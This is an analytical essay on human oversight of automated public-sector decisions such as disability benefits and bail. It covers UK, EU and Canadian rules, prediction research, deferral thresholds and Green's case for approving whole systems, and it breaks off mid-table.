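The draft is also unclear about when the output of a simple rule counts as a decision by the system. When a shop's system rejects a type of payment card that the owner chose not to accept, the ICO considers that the owner made the decision. For the system to have made it, there must be some evaluation or analysis of personal information. Robodebt's averaging surely meets that test, because estimating what a person earned in each fortnight is an evaluation of her circumstances. But someone could argue that the averaging only applied a rule that humans had set, and so fell outside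 the safeguards. The draft would be clearer if it included a benefit calculation among its examples of simple rules and stated whether the system had made a decision.

Organisations often misjudge whether a human is meaningfully involved in their decisions. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy reports that many called their tools decision support, but the evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved. A recruiter who sees only the applicants the software has passed has no part in rejecting the others.

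The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, but the ICO's page still shows the March draft. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform in England and Wales, has chosen public sector automated decisions as a project.

### Older duties on the official

Two rules that English judges use to review official decisions apply whether or not the official uses software. The first comes from a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, but the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with comprehensive schools. The House of Lords held the order unlawful. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

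In the sign-off office, if the ten selected pages mention a physiotherapist but include no report from one, a reasonable official would probably look for the report. More broadly, the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* says that a council may struggle to show it made reasonable inquiries if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from, or how relevant and reliable they are.

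This duty of inquiry is weaker than it sounds because lawyers treat it as part of the test of rationality, as *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* does. A court therefore normally intervenes only when no reasonable official would have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The duty may be stricter where liberty is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case which suggests that the Home Secretary must meet a more demanding standard in some immigration detention decisions.

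The second rule forbids officials to fetter their discretion, that is, to apply a policy so rigidly that they stop considering individual cases. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The Lords allowed the policy because the ministry remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. In *Lavender* (1970), a housing minister refused permission for a gravel pit because his practice was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

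A caseworker who always adopts the score is in much the same position as the housing minister. But the rule protects discretion only where Parliament has granted some. If the law entitles everyone who fails the walking test to a benefit, the official judges the facts but has no general power to make exceptions. An official deciding on a hardship payment usually has that power. Either way, a claimant who wants to challenge the decision has to go to court, normally within three months, and a successful challenge often leads only to a fresh decision by the same office.

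In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asks for human review to meet a standard that neither rule quite sets. On automated decisions, the committee concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". As Crick summarises the passage, the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. He adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

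This kind of independence is hard to prove. A record of the official's first view, made before she saw the recommendation, would be much better evidence of it than her signature.

The committee called for an AI Bill, a new regulator, and prior approval of systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It also wanted organisations to disclose and explain their use of AI where it significantly affects people, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The government had two months to reply, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments, so the committee's standard remains a recommendation.

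### What the EU AI Act asks of the software

The EU's AI Act classes certain AI systems as high-risk, including many used for benefit eligibility, policing, migration and the courts. Article 14(4) requires suppliers to provide these systems in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee them do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | What this leaves open in the claim office |
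|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | An official who sees one claim at a time may miss a fault that shows only across thousands |
| (b) | Remain aware of the risk of automation bias | A warning on the screen may make her aware of the risk without changing what she does |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, for example with the tools available | She may know what a score of 70 means without knowing whether it is right for this claimant |
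| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She may have the button but no time to find out when to press it |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure | A junior caseworker is unlikely to stop every payment in the region on a suspicion |

Most of the gaps in the right-hand column concern the office, and Article 26 addresses some of them. It requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act does not specify a caseload. Article 14 does not generally require a human to take the decision, so the veto office might satisfy it with well-designed software and alert staff while still making solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

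These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those used for benefits and policing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement, in its recitals, to delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which it says made compliance more burdensome than expected.

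If a public authority's system is in service before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the authority and the supplier have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030. The same amendments softened a general duty on staff training. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require competent overseers when it takes effect, though for some claimants that could be almost four years away.

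### Canada ties the human to the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, bases the required human involvement on the harm a system could cause. It applies to federal departments' systems that decide alone or make an assessment for an official. A department answers a questionnaire about the system and its effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and the answers determine which of four impact levels applies. At Levels I and II, where effects are modest and probably reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard to reverse, people must intervene at specified points and a human must make the final decision.

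This avoids requiring the same human effort for a fishing licence as for a deportation, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the questionnaire. Level III starts just above 50% of the maximum impact score, and a department that scores at least 80% for its safeguards gets a 15% reduction. A system that starts at 55% can therefore fall to Level II, where a human is no longer required. That may be sensible if the safeguards are good. However, the department answers the questionnaire itself, and the level is set for the system as a whole, even though a small payment that most recipients would barely miss may be one recipient's rent.

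Even at the higher levels, requiring a human to make the final decision does not specify how closely that person must review the file. Ben Green has found the same weakness in many policies that require human oversight (see "The case for overseeing the system instead of each decision").

### One official and 100 recommendations a day

Suppose an official in the sign-off office handles 100 disability claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which gives her four and a half minutes for each. She has had a day's training, can open the full file, and may change any outcome without asking a manager. She changed three of the last 2,000 recommendations she reviewed.

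Under the ICO's criteria, the reviewer has the necessary authority and can act before the letter goes out. But it is doubtful that her training is adequate, and she can hardly take account of the relevant data if it is somewhere in 200 pages she has no time to open. Many of her approvals would probably count as solely automated decisions. That would not in itself make them unlawful, but the office would have to apply the safeguards in Article 22C and have a proper legal basis for using health data.

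A court applying SCHUFA would be interested that the official changed three of 2,000 recommendations, because this suggests, but does not prove, that the office draws strongly on the score. A diligent official would have produced the same record if the software had been right the other 1,997 times. The court would also want to know how often she opened the full file, and how independent staff decided a sample of the same claims without seeing the recommendations.

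Under *Tameside*, a court would look at particular files. Four and a half minutes may be ample for a claim with one clear medical report, but far too little for one in which two doctors disagree. The fettering rule would matter only if the reviewer had some discretion. She would find it difficult to meet the Joint Committee's standard of independence, because she sees the suggested outcome before she has formed a view.

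Under the AI Act, the supplier could satisfy every item of Article 14(4) even if the reviewer approved everything. The complaint would be against her employer, for failing to give her the support that Article 26 requires. In Canada, the requirement would depend on the level the form assigned. Level II decisions wouldn't need her signature. At Level III, a human must make the final decision, and her signature would meet that requirement, at least on paper.

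Now suppose the office reorganises her day but keeps the total at 100 claims. She spends one minute on each of 90 straightforward awards at the full rate, and the other six hours on ten proposed refusals, at 36 minutes each with the whole file open. Her involvement in the refusals looks meaningful on almost any of these tests, but the 90 awards are probably still solely automated. Few of those 90 claimants will complain, because they received everything they asked for, but the office still needs a legal basis for deciding their claims this way.

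The weak point in this arrangement is how claims are sorted. If software labels a claim as a full award when the claimant was entitled to a higher rate she did not know to ask for, the official will spend one minute on it, and neither the official nor the claimant is likely to notice the error.

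## The case for giving each decision to whoever errs less

The reorganised office sorts its claims by proposed outcome, but it could sort them by accuracy instead. The software would then decide every claim on which its mistakes do less harm than an official's, and officials would decide the rest. On this view nobody has a standing right to decide, so an official keeps authority over a kind of claim only while she handles it better than the software does.

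This view depends on the factual claim, which Huq also relied on, that machines often make fewer mistakes than officials. Researchers have been testing versions of that claim for almost a century.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. To predict who would succeed on parole, he counted how many of 21 facts about each person, such as age, crime and sentence, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

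The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of this kind in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction a person weighs the evidence in their head, and in statistical prediction a fixed formula combines it. The formulas did at least as well as the people in almost every study. By 1996 the collection had grown to 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the person was clearly better in eight. "Clearly better" meant a gap roughly as large as the one between getting 50% and 60% of predictions right. In most of the studies the people had all the information the formula used, and more. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, analysed this research more fully and put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

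Having more information than a formula helps people less when they also respond to things that do not matter. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts, describes a judge as working from the recorded facts, some unrecorded ones (such as signs of remorse) and noise, which includes the defendant's manner and the judge's tiredness. A formula misses the unrecorded facts but also avoids the noise, so the judge does better only if the unrecorded facts improve decisions more than the noise worsens them.

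Meehl's finding concerns how to combine evidence, and people can still gather much of it. One of the winning formulas, from 1941, predicted how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy, and many of its 30 inputs were judgments by the hospital staff. It correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists identified 52%. A claim office could do the same by having the caseworker meet the claimant and rate how well she walks, then using software to combine the rating with the medical records. This is nearly the reverse of the sign-off office, where software selects the evidence and a person decides.

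Some practitioners reply that they use both methods. Grove and Meehl answer that when the formula and the committee disagree about an applicant, nobody can both admit and reject her. Others complain that statistics are irrelevant to a unique person. Grove and Meehl reply that a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette just once would still have every reason to prefer a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers to one with five. This is a good answer to that complaint, but it does not answer Binns, who objects to generalising itself.

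For fairness, the review of 136 studies left out some comparisons in which the clinicians could decline the hardest cases. Its totals therefore show who does better over a whole set of cases, but not which cases each should take.

### Bail in New York

The best-known modern evidence comes from bail decisions. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail, based on whether he is likely to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program to predict this and compared it with the judges, using about 758,000 cases from 2008 to 2013.

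Comparing how often officials and algorithms err is difficult because some of the outcomes are never observed. If a judge jails a man before trial, nobody can observe whether he would have returned to court. Released defendants with the same record may not be a reliable guide, because the judge may have jailed him for something the record omits, such as a gang tattoo. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Benefit offices face it too, since they seldom learn whether a refused claimant was entitled to the benefit unless she appeals.

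New York's courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Kleinberg and colleagues used these facts to compare a program's choices with those of judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The two see similar defendants, and court records show how all 90 of those the lenient judge released behaved. The researchers can have the program pick ten of those 90 to jail, then count how many of the other 80 missed court. If 12 did, compared with 15 of the strict judge's 80, the program chose better. This method can only test whom to jail in addition to those the lenient judge jailed. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try various assumptions.

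In their simulation, following the program could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" mostly means failing to return to court, but violent crime fell too. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A program trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, which suggests that some of their errors came from inconsistency.

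Pooling the judges in this way requires strong assumptions, including that they all want the same things and have equally good private information. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, dropped these assumptions and tested each judge separately. Suppose a judge releases some high-risk defendants, and 35% of them miss court. She also jails some low-risk defendants of the same race and age group, at most 20% of whom would have missed court. If only race and age affect how much she minds each kind of mistake, no private information could justify both choices.

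Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 busiest judges, and at least five (20%) failed. The true number may be higher, because the test resolves every doubt about what judges knew in their favor. But it could still wrongly fail a judge who cared about something else, such as a defendant's family. The failures all came from decisions about defendants at the extremes of the risk range, and every judge passed when Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at defendants in the middle.

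Rambachan's simulations support automating fewer decisions than the headline figures from 2018 did. In them, replacing the error-prone judges with an algorithm only at the two ends of the risk range never made outcomes worse, and improved them by up to 20% on a combined measure of missed court dates and jailing. Replacing those judges in every case could make outcomes up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight a policymaker gave to missed court dates and to jailing.

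*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that a different tool did worse than the judge. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on age and criminal record, used in Dane County, Wisconsin. In hearings where the judge did not see its recommendation, the tool would have required cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge required it in about 25%. Even allowing for the outcomes nobody could observe, the tool would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3, a 2024 language model far weaker than today's, would have done so too.

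These results conflict less than they seem to. Kleinberg and colleagues held the jailing rate fixed and compared how well the program and the judges ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested recommendations as issued, with a cut-off that made the tool harsher than the judge. A more lenient cut-off might have narrowed the gap. The tools also differ. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most of those in real use are old-fashioned points systems, not machine learning programs like the one in the New York study. These differences are too large to justify trusting or distrusting machines in general, so an office has to test the program it means to use against the officials it employs.

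Whoever errs less may still err often. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on humanitarian aid, discusses a cash programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find the poorest households. The programme missed 53% of the households it was meant to reach. The government's alternative, choosing by area, would have missed between 55% and 67%. A means test would have missed about 37%, but Togo did not have the household register it needed.

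### When the machine should pass a claim on

The New York results suggest giving the machine the clear cases and people the doubtful ones. The engineer C.K. Chow had worked out where to draw that line, for machines that may decline to classify an item, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and declining as a loss of *d*. If the machine's best answer has probability *m* of being right, its expected loss is 1 − *m*, so the machine should decline whenever 1 − *m* is greater than *d*. If the loss from a human check is a tenth of the loss from a mistake, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

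Chow's rule treats all mistakes alike, but a benefit office should not. Suppose the office assigns a loss of 10 to wrongly refusing the warehouse worker, because she may go months without an income, and a loss of 1 to wrongly paying someone. Review by an official has an expected loss of 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from the official's own mistakes and 0.2 from the time the official spends. If the claimant is entitled with probability *p*, refusing has an expected loss of 10*p* and granting has one of 1 − *p*. The office should refuse, grant or review, whichever has the lowest expected loss.

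| *p* | Machine refuses | Machine grants | Official reviews | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Machine refuses |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Refusal and review tie |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Official reviews |
| 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Official reviews |
| 0.70 | 7.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Machine grants |

Setting 10*p* equal to 0.5 gives the lower threshold, 0.05, and setting 1 − *p* equal to 0.5 gives the upper one, 0.5. The machine refuses when *p* is below 0.05, grants when it is above 0.5 and passes the cases in between to a person. A refusal must be more than 95% likely to be correct, but a grant only more than 50%, because a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrongful grant.

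If the machine decided every case, it would switch from refusing to granting where 10*p* equals 1 − *p*, at *p* = 1/11, or about 0.09. Its expected cost peaks there at about 0.91, so if review cost more than that, the office should never use it. All this assumes that *p* is accurate, so that about 20 of every 100 claimants with a *p* of 0.2 are entitled (see "Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?").

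### Letting the machine grant but not refuse

Many people would accept automatic awards but not automatic refusals. The same arithmetic can measure the downside of that preference. Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims. The machine gives 200 of them a *p* below 0.05, averaging 0.02, another 300 a *p* between 0.05 and 0.5, and the other 500 a *p* above 0.5, averaging 0.9.

| Rule | Low claims (200) | Middle claims (300) | High claims (500) | Total cost | Claims reviewed |
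|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide everything | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Machine grants and refuses | 40 | 150 | 50 | 240 | 300 |
| Machine grants only | 100 | 150 | 50 | 300 | 500 |

Banning machine refusals adds 60 to the total cost, but the office keeps 200 of the 260 it saved by bringing in the machine. Staffing may be the larger problem, because reviews rise from 300 to 500. The machine would wrongly refuse four of the 200 low claims (2%). The ban is meant to protect those four people, but an official might wrongly refuse some of them too.

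The ban also insures the office against overconfident software. If 5% of those 200 claimants are in fact entitled, automatic refusals cost 100 and the ban costs nothing extra. If the share is higher, the ban saves money. An office that has not thoroughly checked its software's probabilities therefore has a practical reason for the ban, apart from any principle about who should refuse people.

A ban on automated refusals should also cover partial awards and delays. Someone given a standard award may have a claim to the higher rate, so the machine should be allowed to grant only the full amount. Delay can also work as a refusal. Nowak's own system is a model for ranking households for aid, which has not yet been trained on any real data. Under its rule, software may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone. Households at the bottom of the queue still get nothing if reviewers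 never reach them, so the rule protects them only if it also sets a date by which a person must look at every claim.

### Learning where officials err

In the example, officials have the same average error cost, 0.3, on every claim, but real officials are better at some claims than others. On the 200 low claims, this assumption gives officials a higher total error cost than the machine (60 compared with 40), though most officials would probably do quite well on claims that are nearly hopeless.

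Under Chow's rule, a program passes cases to a person based only on its own uncertainty. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposes "learning to defer", in which the program also learns how well the person performs on each kind of case and passes on those where the person is likely to do better. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, this could make the combined system more accurate and less biased, even when the decision-makers were biased.

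Suppose officials judge mental health claims well, with an average loss of 0.1 from their mistakes, and back injury claims poorly, with an average loss of 0.6. Adding 0.2 for time brings the total loss from review to 0.3 for mental health claims and 0.8 for back injury claims. The machine should then refuse mental health claims with a *p* below 0.03 and grant those above 0.7. For back injury claims, it should refuse below 0.08 and grant above 0.2. A claimant with a *p* of 0.3 would see an official if she had depression but get an automatic award if she had a bad back.

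Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a program in one step. They add "pass to the human" to the answers it can choose from. During training, the program gets credit for the correct answer, and also for passing the case on if the human got it right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the program learns the best possible rule, which is to pass a case on when the human is more likely to be right than the program's best answer.

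The training requires two things that benefit offices often lack: a record of what officials decided without seeing the machine's output and a reliable record of the right answer. The results may also go out of date quickly, because officials who used to see all kinds of claims will now see mainly difficult ones. They may become more expert, or more tired and suspicious, and either would change their error rates.

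Ben-Michael and colleagues offer a more cautious rule for offices with incomplete records. It keeps the human's decision unless the machine would do better even under the worst assumption about the missing outcomes. In Dane County, the rule left the decision to the judge for all but a few defendants, who had high scores on nearly every risk. It improved the worst-case error rate by only 0.4 of a percentage point.

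### When an official should override

Meehl's 1954 book contains the standard example of a justified override. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Meehl did not think this gave clinicians general permission to override formulas, because they tend to see far more such exceptions than there are.

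An official should override the machine when outside information moves *p* across one of the thresholds. Suppose the machine estimates *p* at 0.03 for a claimant and proposes a refusal, but a caseworker has watched the claimant struggle across the waiting room. If entitled claimants are four times as likely to struggle this way as others, the odds rise from 3 in 97 to 12 in 97, and *p* rises to about 0.11. This is above 0.09, so she should grant the claim even if she has to decide on the spot. If they are only twice as likely to struggle, *p* rises to about 0.06. She should then stop the automatic refusal and investigate the claim properly, but she does not yet have enough evidence to grant it.

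For a claimant who started at 0.01, the stronger observation raises *p* only to about 0.04, so the refusal should stand. The same observation therefore justifies an override for one claimant but not another, which many caseworkers would find hard to accept.

The information also has to be something the score doesn't already reflect. If the file contains a doctor's note about the claimant's walking, and the machine has used it, a caseworker who adjusts for what she saw may be counting the same fact twice. Listing the facts behind the score on the screen would help. Officials are unlikely to do these sums in their heads, and field trials have to test whether their overrides improve decisions in practice (see "Do human overrides improve decisions?").

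### Reversible steps and AI agents

Reaching a conclusion and acting on it carry different risks, and an office can set a separate limit for each. If the office paid a provisional benefit until an official had heard any challenge, the harm from a wrongful refusal might fall from 10 to 2. The machine could then refuse claims with a probability of entitlement below 0.25, although the office would have to count the payments to people who turned out not to be entitled. Making a step easier to reverse can therefore both reduce the harm from mistakes and justify more automation.

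A step is reversible only if someone notices the mistake and can undo it before it does serious harm. The Australian government eventually refunded payments on the false Robodebt debts, but it could not undo the years people had spent dealing with them. An automatic refusal that the claimant can appeal is less reversible than it looks if she needs the money for rent before the appeal is decided.

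These limits matter most for AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. An agent handling the warehouse worker's claim might write to the hospital, read the reply, update her file and book a medical examination. It might also stop a benefit she already receives. A needless letter to the hospital is a loss of perhaps 0.05, which is less than the 0.2 lost in an official's time to approve it, so the agent should send the letter without asking. Wrongly stopping her benefit is a loss of 10, so the agent should ask an official unless it is at least 95% sure that stopping the benefit is right.

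The chance of a mistake also grows over a long task. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Earlier mistakes can distort the probabilities the agent gives later. If the hospital is slow to reply and the agent closes the request, it may give the claimant a very low *p* because her file is incomplete. An official who approves the last step should therefore be able to see the earlier ones, including any requests that went unanswered.

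### Contested goals, changed populations and limited staff

Giving each decision to whoever errs less assumes that people agree on what counts as an error and how bad each error is, so the choice depends on values as well as evidence. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues asked how heavily an unnecessary cash bail must count, relative to a wrong release, for the judge to be a better choice than the tool. If the wrong release led to a missed court date, the judge was clearly better when the unnecessary bail counted at least 1.63 times as much. If it led to a violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. Below these thresholds, the data did not show which was better, and the tool was not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100.

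The 10 in the benefit example is a value of this kind. A government that set it at 3 would let the machine refuse anyone whose chance of being entitled was below about 0.17, so a claimant with a one in eight chance would no longer see an official. Defenders of the accuracy view reply that officials apply such weights too, without writing them down, and that the public can at least argue about a published number. This reply is strong where the law defines the right answer, as the walking rule does, but much weaker for the conflicts Zacka describes, which have no agreed right answer.

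A program can also be accurate for one population and wrong for another. The New York data end in 2013, and in 2019 the state substantially changed the conditions under which judges can set bail, so Rambachan and Ludwig leave open how far their results still apply. Grove and Meehl think people exaggerate this problem. They argue that formulas with crude weights usually stay accurate in new settings, that clinicians also rely on experience from elsewhere, and that a clerk can check a formula locally by counting its hits and misses. They are probably right about gradual differences between places, but not about changes in the rules. If Parliament cut the walking distance from 50 metres to 20, officials could read the new rule on the first day, while a program trained on old claims would keep applying the old one until someone retrained it.

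The tally is also harder to keep once the machine refuses claims, because nobody learns which refusals were wrong. The office could send a random 2% of refusals to an official. With 50,000 claims a year in the same proportions as before, the machine would refuse 10,000 and officials would check 200. They should find about four entitled claimants if the machine's probabilities are right, and about ten if 5% of those refused are in fact entitled. The check would cost little but take about a year to give a clear warning.

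The thresholds also assume that an official is available whenever review is worth its cost. If the office can review only 150 of its 300 middle claims, it should start with those near 0.09, where review saves most. In effect, this raises the cost of review. At a cost of 0.8, the machine would refuse below 0.08 and grant above 0.2, so a staff shortage would lead mainly to more automatic awards, many of them to people who are probably not entitled. A finance ministry would be unlikely to accept that and might insist that a wrongful grant costs more than 1, in which case the machine would refuse more people instead.

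Moon and Guha (2026) show mathematically in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that working strictly down a ranked list can also widen the relative gap between groups without limit as resources shrink. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and a generous budget reaches 900 of the first and 850 of the second. After cuts, the budget covers only the top band of the list, which contains 50 people from the first group and ten from the second. Members of the two groups had almost the same chance of being reached before the cuts, but members of the first are now five times as likely to be reached.

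An official working down the same list by hand would produce the same gap, so the objection is more to strict ranking than to machines. Moon and Guha compare strict ranking with a system that guarantees each category a fixed share. A claim office could similarly reserve some review hours for each type of disability, but some of those hours would then go to claims where an official is less likely to change the result.

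## The case for overseeing the system instead of each decision

Some people want a human to make the final decision on each claim, and others want whichever is more accurate, the human or the software, to make it. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks governments should first settle whether to use the software at all. Instead of checking decisions one by one, he proposes institutional oversight, in which a public body justifies and tests the whole system and gets it approved before using it on anyone.

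### What 41 policies ask of people

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents on how people should oversee government software: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores for criminal defendants and for families reported to child welfare services.

| What the policy does | Documents | Example | Why Green expects it to fail |
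|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes systems, and an office can always add a token one |
| Stresses human discretion | 14 | The Public Safety Assessment's developer insists that judges need not follow it | People tend to override the wrong recommendations |
| Demands "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines the term, and its usual ingredients do not reliably help |

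Twelve of the laws and bills in the first row also let people ask for a human review afterwards. Green objects that this leaves it to people whom the decision has already harmed to seek a review, and many of them lack the means or knowledge to do so. The policies in the last row broadly call for a reviewer who can disagree with the software, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information. Green reads the experimental research as showing that none of these three conditions can be relied on (see "Do officials follow the machine too readily?" and "Do human overrides improve decisions?").

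Part of the argument does not depend on experiments. An office usually buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green thinks judging a machine's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is probably true when the official and the software use the same file, but less clear when the official has information that the software lacks, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg.

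### How a safeguard becomes a licence

If reviewers cannot do the job, requiring them may do harm by making people comfortable with software that nobody should use. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors, bias and due process, but it let judges consult the score when sentencing if they also received a list of these concerns and used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

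Green finds the court's condition circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. This is a little unfair to the court, which could coherently let a score make the difference in a close case without letting it decide the case alone. But nobody can check afterwards which of these a judge did, so the condition gives defendants little protection. Green advises that if a government would trust software only with frequent human overrides, it should repair the software or stop using it.

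Human review also lets an agency promote its software while disclaiming responsibility for it. Austria's employment service promoted its program for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed to the program's limits, the service called it only a "second opinion" for advisers to review.

### The moral crumple zone

When such a system fails, the blame tends to fall on the frontline staff who used it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had already admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the department's leaders and the vendors chose to put the system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

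Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators relied on readings from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed "human error", and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish acknowledges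 that the operators made serious mistakes.

The caseworker in the sign-off office is exposed in the same way. If the software leaves the physiotherapist's report out of its ten pages and the caseworker approves the refusal, the file records the decision as hers. It does not mention the manager who gave her 100 claims a day or the supplier whose program chose the pages. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures like this are often outside the reviewer's control, and that UK and EU law should take this into account when assigning responsibility instead of making reviewers scapegoats.

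An official who had the whole file and an hour to read it is still at fault if they didn't. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) offer a reasonable test in *Humans in the Loop*: a person can fairly answer for a decision if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make it.

### Nine jobs for one official

Lawmakers who require human involvement seldom specify the human's role. Crootof and colleagues describe nine possible roles, and one person may fill several of them.

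| Role | In the claim office, the official |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Notices that the software has counted old holiday pay as wages |
| Resilience | Takes over, or stops the letters, when the system breaks down |
| Justificatory | Gives the claimant reasons that she can accept or contest |
| Dignitary | Deals with the claimant as a person and not as a record |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision, fairly or as a scapegoat |
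| Stand-in | Shows that the department has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slows the process, so that a faulty update cannot refuse thousands of people overnight |
| Warm body | Keeps a job |
| Interface | Helps claimants to use the system |

Green's evidence mostly concerns the corrective role. An official who catches few errors may still slow down a runaway system or give a claimant a proper hearing, so poor results in experiments do not show that she is useless. But if a department hired her to catch errors and learns that she catches none, it should not use her other roles to justify keeping her. If the law specified which role the official was meant to fill, an inspector would know what to measure.

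Crootof and colleagues warn against assuming that human and machine strengths simply add up and inserting a person wherever software has a weakness. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A hurried official may add delay and prejudice without adding any judgment. They take no side on how much to automate, but they want regulators to set rules for the whole system, including the screen, the training and the staffing, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

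### Justify the system, then ask permission

Green's remedy for high-stakes decisions has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report to justify the system, starting with whether the use is acceptable at all. Green considers some uses unacceptable, including police facial recognition, because greater accuracy would not remove the injustice.

For other uses, the agency assesses how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the software is. Trustworthy software has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, predicts something that people can measure properly, and is open to inspection, including its code and training data. The agency applies a stricter standard when the stakes are higher.

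| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
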